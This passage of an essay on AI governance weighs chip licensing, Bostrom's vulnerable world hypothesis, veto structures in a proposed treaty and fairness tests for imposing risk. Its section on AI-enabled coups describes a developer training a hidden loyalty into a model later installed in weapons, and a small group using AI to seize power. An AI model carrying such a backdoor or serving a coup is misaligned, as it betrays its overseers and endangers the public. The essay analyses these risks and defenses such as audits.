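| International threshold | Approval above 10²² operations, a ban above 10²⁴ | None |

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* supports the bill and quotes a clause saying that the bill does not require a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The bill would therefore check where chips are without licensing their use.

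In *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law doubts that location checks would work at scale and compares them with the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that was deliberately built to give the authorities access. In 1994 a researcher found a serious flaw in it, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The comparison fits a renewable license better than a location check, because a location check only has the chip answer a message, which doesn't give anyone control of it. A location check would still give attackers something else to study, as any added security mechanism does.

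### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom makes the best-known argument for controls this strong in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. He argues that governments couldn't have kept the secret for long or removed all the glass, and that somebody would have used the bomb.

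1. If technology keeps developing, people will eventually discover something that lets small groups devastate civilization.
2. A few people will want to use it, whatever happens to them afterward.
3. Nobody will be able to keep it from them or build an adequate defense in time.
4. So civilization will survive only if governments can stop nearly every attempt in advance, and if every country does so.

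He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The second premise holds even if very few people want to cause such destruction. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 of them worldwide, and police who stopped 99.9 percent would still miss eight. Civilization could survive the loss of eight cities, but not eight releases of a virus if each release could kill billions.

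Threats of punishment don't work on people who expect to die. Persuasion is of limited help, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a disaster. Bostrom thinks halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. To illustrate the policing that might be necessary, he imagines everyone wearing cameras and microphones around their necks, with software checking for suspicious behavior. At $140 a person each year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

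He doesn't recommend it. He regards the hypothesis as an open question and says almost nothing about the disadvantages of surveillance and world government, which he thinks people already know. But he considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because there might be only days to react once a black ball appeared. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would be risky even if nobody intended to put it into full use.

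Bostrom describes a second kind of vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something disastrous. In a footnote he gives the example of a race to build superintelligence, where the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

### Which premises AI meets

AI would be a black ball of the first kind only if it made mass killing easy for people who otherwise couldn't manage it. The 2025 trial with laboratory novices was inconclusive. The evidence on hacking is stronger, but a $1,000 browser exploit is far less harmful than an attack that kills 15 percent of humanity.

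AI also fits the third premise badly, at least for now. The chips needed to train a frontier model are expensive and come from very few factories, so they are more like enriched uranium than glass, which is everywhere. That is a reason to control chips instead of watching everyone. Chip controls would become less effective if better methods let people train dangerous models on home computers, and they are already less effective where developers have published weights. Scher and colleagues would limit further training of models that are already public to 10²³ operations, but would not limit their use.

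The race describes AI better, since a race needs only a few developers who can cause a catastrophe and have a reason to keep going. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei rejected a pause partly for the same reason. Each side can reason this way about the other, even if both would prefer to stop.

But the race argument supports an agreement among a few governments and companies, not surveillance of whole populations. It also doesn't support a purely national license, because the government that issues the license may itself be in the race.

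In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable to small groups, and warned against relying too much on governance. Also, no number of harmless inventions could refute the hypothesis, since the next one might always be catastrophic. A government therefore can't use it to decide how much freedom to give up. Bostrom could fairly reply that this is no reason to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

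A more awkward objection comes from his own definitions. He counts ideologies and the designs of institutions as technologies, so an authority able to stop any large computation in the world might be a black ball too. He notes that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Harsh surveillance could also turn more people against the society it was meant to protect. Anyone arguing for worldwide control has to show that such an authority would be less dangerous than the technology.

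### Rulers who need nobody

Dictators have always needed soldiers to obey them, officials to collect taxes and most workers to turn up. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists, whoever controlled the systems would no longer need those people to cooperate. The plotters could be a president and a few advisers, or the executives of an AI company.

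The three researchers describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys only him. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model, and an army might later install that model in its weapons without knowing about the loyalty. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking or planning, and use it before others could respond.

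The argument depends on AI that can replace people in most of the jobs a ruler needs done. An army of drones still needs mechanics and fuel, and mechanics can go on strike. But a ruler would only have to replace enough people that the rest could no longer stop him. The AI wouldn't have to be superintelligent for that, so this danger could arrive before the one MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent.

Licensing could increase this danger by giving fewer people access to the best systems. The danger would be greatest if officials could exempt their own projects and refuse everyone else a license. The treaty would also preserve some existing advantages, because companies could go on using models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while newcomers could train theirs with at most 10²⁴. Gathering the chips into a few declared facilities would make them easier to inspect, but also easier for a government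 to seize. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the treaty might be able to start building superintelligence quickly, because the chips would still exist.

Licensing could also reduce the danger. A register of chips would make a secret project harder to hide, and examiners could test a model for hidden loyalties before an army adopted it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend such audits, along with rules against using AI for coups and wider sharing of powerful capabilities. A license could enforce the audits and the rules but might hinder wider sharing.

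Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is more likely than their treaty to lead to tyranny, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This is a serious reply if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. But they compare the treaty with no intervention at all. Governments could instead audit several competing developers without taking control of every large cluster.

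### Who holds the keys

Whether licensing makes a coup more likely depends largely on how many independent bodies must approve an exception. Suppose three bodies oversee a license, and each has a 10 percent chance, independent of the others, of trying to abuse its power during a decade. If any one of them could authorize a forbidden training run, the chance of abuse would be about 27 percent. If all three had to agree, it would be 0.1 percent.

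Under a unanimity rule, any one of the three could block a harmless run. If each independently had a 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance of a wrongful refusal would be about 27 percent. A legislature that mainly fears coups should accept that risk, since a blocked run usually does less damage than a private army.

MIRI's treaty is close to the unanimous version. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve any training run above 10²² operations, and each member of the Executive Council, initially just those two countries, can veto the technical body's decisions. Neither country could lawfully exempt itself, but their failings might be related, since both governments might want exemptions for their armed forces. The council also needs consensus to change policy, so either country could keep the restrictions in place after the danger had passed, unless the other left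 the treaty. The article on training gives a developer no appeal if an inspector refuses approval.

ControlAI's plan would come closer to putting one body, a national regulator, in sole control. The regulator's board would set the thresholds and could order shutdowns, but the plan doesn't say who would appoint or dismiss board members. The plan is also written mainly for companies. If licenses didn't bind the government, they could prevent a coup by a company executive but not one by a president.

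A renewable license built into American chips would give the United States control over their use worldwide. Foreigners might reasonably expect it to use that control for more than safety. A July 2025 draft of the bill, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), declares that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide, to advance the aims of the United States and its allies.

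### Who bears the risk and who bears the cost

A catastrophe caused by unrestricted AI would endanger nearly everyone alive, including a farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot. The harms of restricting AI would fall on a different but overlapping group. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up some useful AI and hurt industry and financial markets. Some researchers would lose their field, and patients would wait longer for treatments that AI might have discovered.

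Countries outside the treaty would be even worse off. Members would deny them AI chips, could impose sanctions, and might do more to stop a country they thought was building superintelligence. Joining would avoid this but wouldn't give a country a seat on the council, and governments without a seat could take part in its discussions only if invited. The council's members would pay the budget, which spares poor countries the expense but also gives them less leverage.

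The farmer in Malawi therefore has a grievance against both arrangements, because she can't vote for the people who make the decisions in either. Without a treaty, a few foreign companies decide how much danger she faces. This treaty would let two foreign governments decide how long she waits for any benefits AI might bring her.

### Two tests of fairness

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003) that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving can meet this condition because drivers endanger one another but all gain from being able to travel. A factory's profits for its shareholders can't justify endangering its neighbors, even if the profits are larger than the harm.

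Unrestricted AI fails the condition if the farmer shares the danger but gets little of the benefit. The draft treaty does better because protection from a catastrophe is a large advantage to her, but giving two countries a veto and her country no vote is hardly equitable. Supporters could improve the treaty by adding rotating seats, guaranteed access to approved models and a share of the monitored computing power. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial precedent, since it promised peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb.

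Contractualists, following T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), instead judge a rule by whether anyone could reasonably reject it. They compare the strongest objection that any individual has to each option, so many small objections can't add up to outweigh a large one. The size of an objection depends on what the person stands to lose and, in one common version of the theory, how likely the loss is.

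The two tests can disagree about delay. Suppose a new generation of AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. If it doesn't, it will lead to a treatment that saves a fifth of 1,000 patients, all of whom would die if the treatment came ten years later. Release would raise each patient's chance of survival from zero to 19.8 percent and lower everyone else's by one percentage point. A patient's complaint against delay is therefore almost 20 times as strong as a healthy person's complaint against release, so this version of contractualism favors release.

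Hansson's condition forbids release, because billions of people would bear the risk and almost none of them would ever need the treatment. The expected totals also favor forbidding it, since release would save 198 patients on average, while the expected number of deaths from a catastrophe, in a world of eight billion people, is 80 million.

Some contractualists would consider the harm people actually suffer, without discounting each person's complaint by the odds. That doesn't obviously help here, because some patients would almost certainly die from the delay, while there is a 99 percent chance that nobody would die from the release.

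The conflict shrinks if the benefits are widespread. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 60 million preventable deaths, close to the 80 million expected from release. Bostrom similarly says in a footnote that waiting may look much worse to someone who cares a lot about people dying now. Hansson would still want to know whether the treatments would reach Malawi.

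The tests can also give different results for the treaty. Suppose unrestricted AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the figure Scher and colleagues often use, and that the United States and China will accept a treaty only if they alone control it. The farmer's complaint about having no vote is real, but it is weaker than anyone's complaint about a 10 percent chance of being killed, so a contractualist could accept the treaty on those terms. Hansson's condition, as he states it, makes no exception for cases in which powerful countries refuse to be fair. Neither the treaty nor unrestricted AI would meet it, and it provides no way to judge which is worse.

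If the two governments could share control with little loss of safety, the disagreement would disappear. The farmer could then reasonably reject a treaty that excluded her country, because a fairer one would protect everyone about as well.
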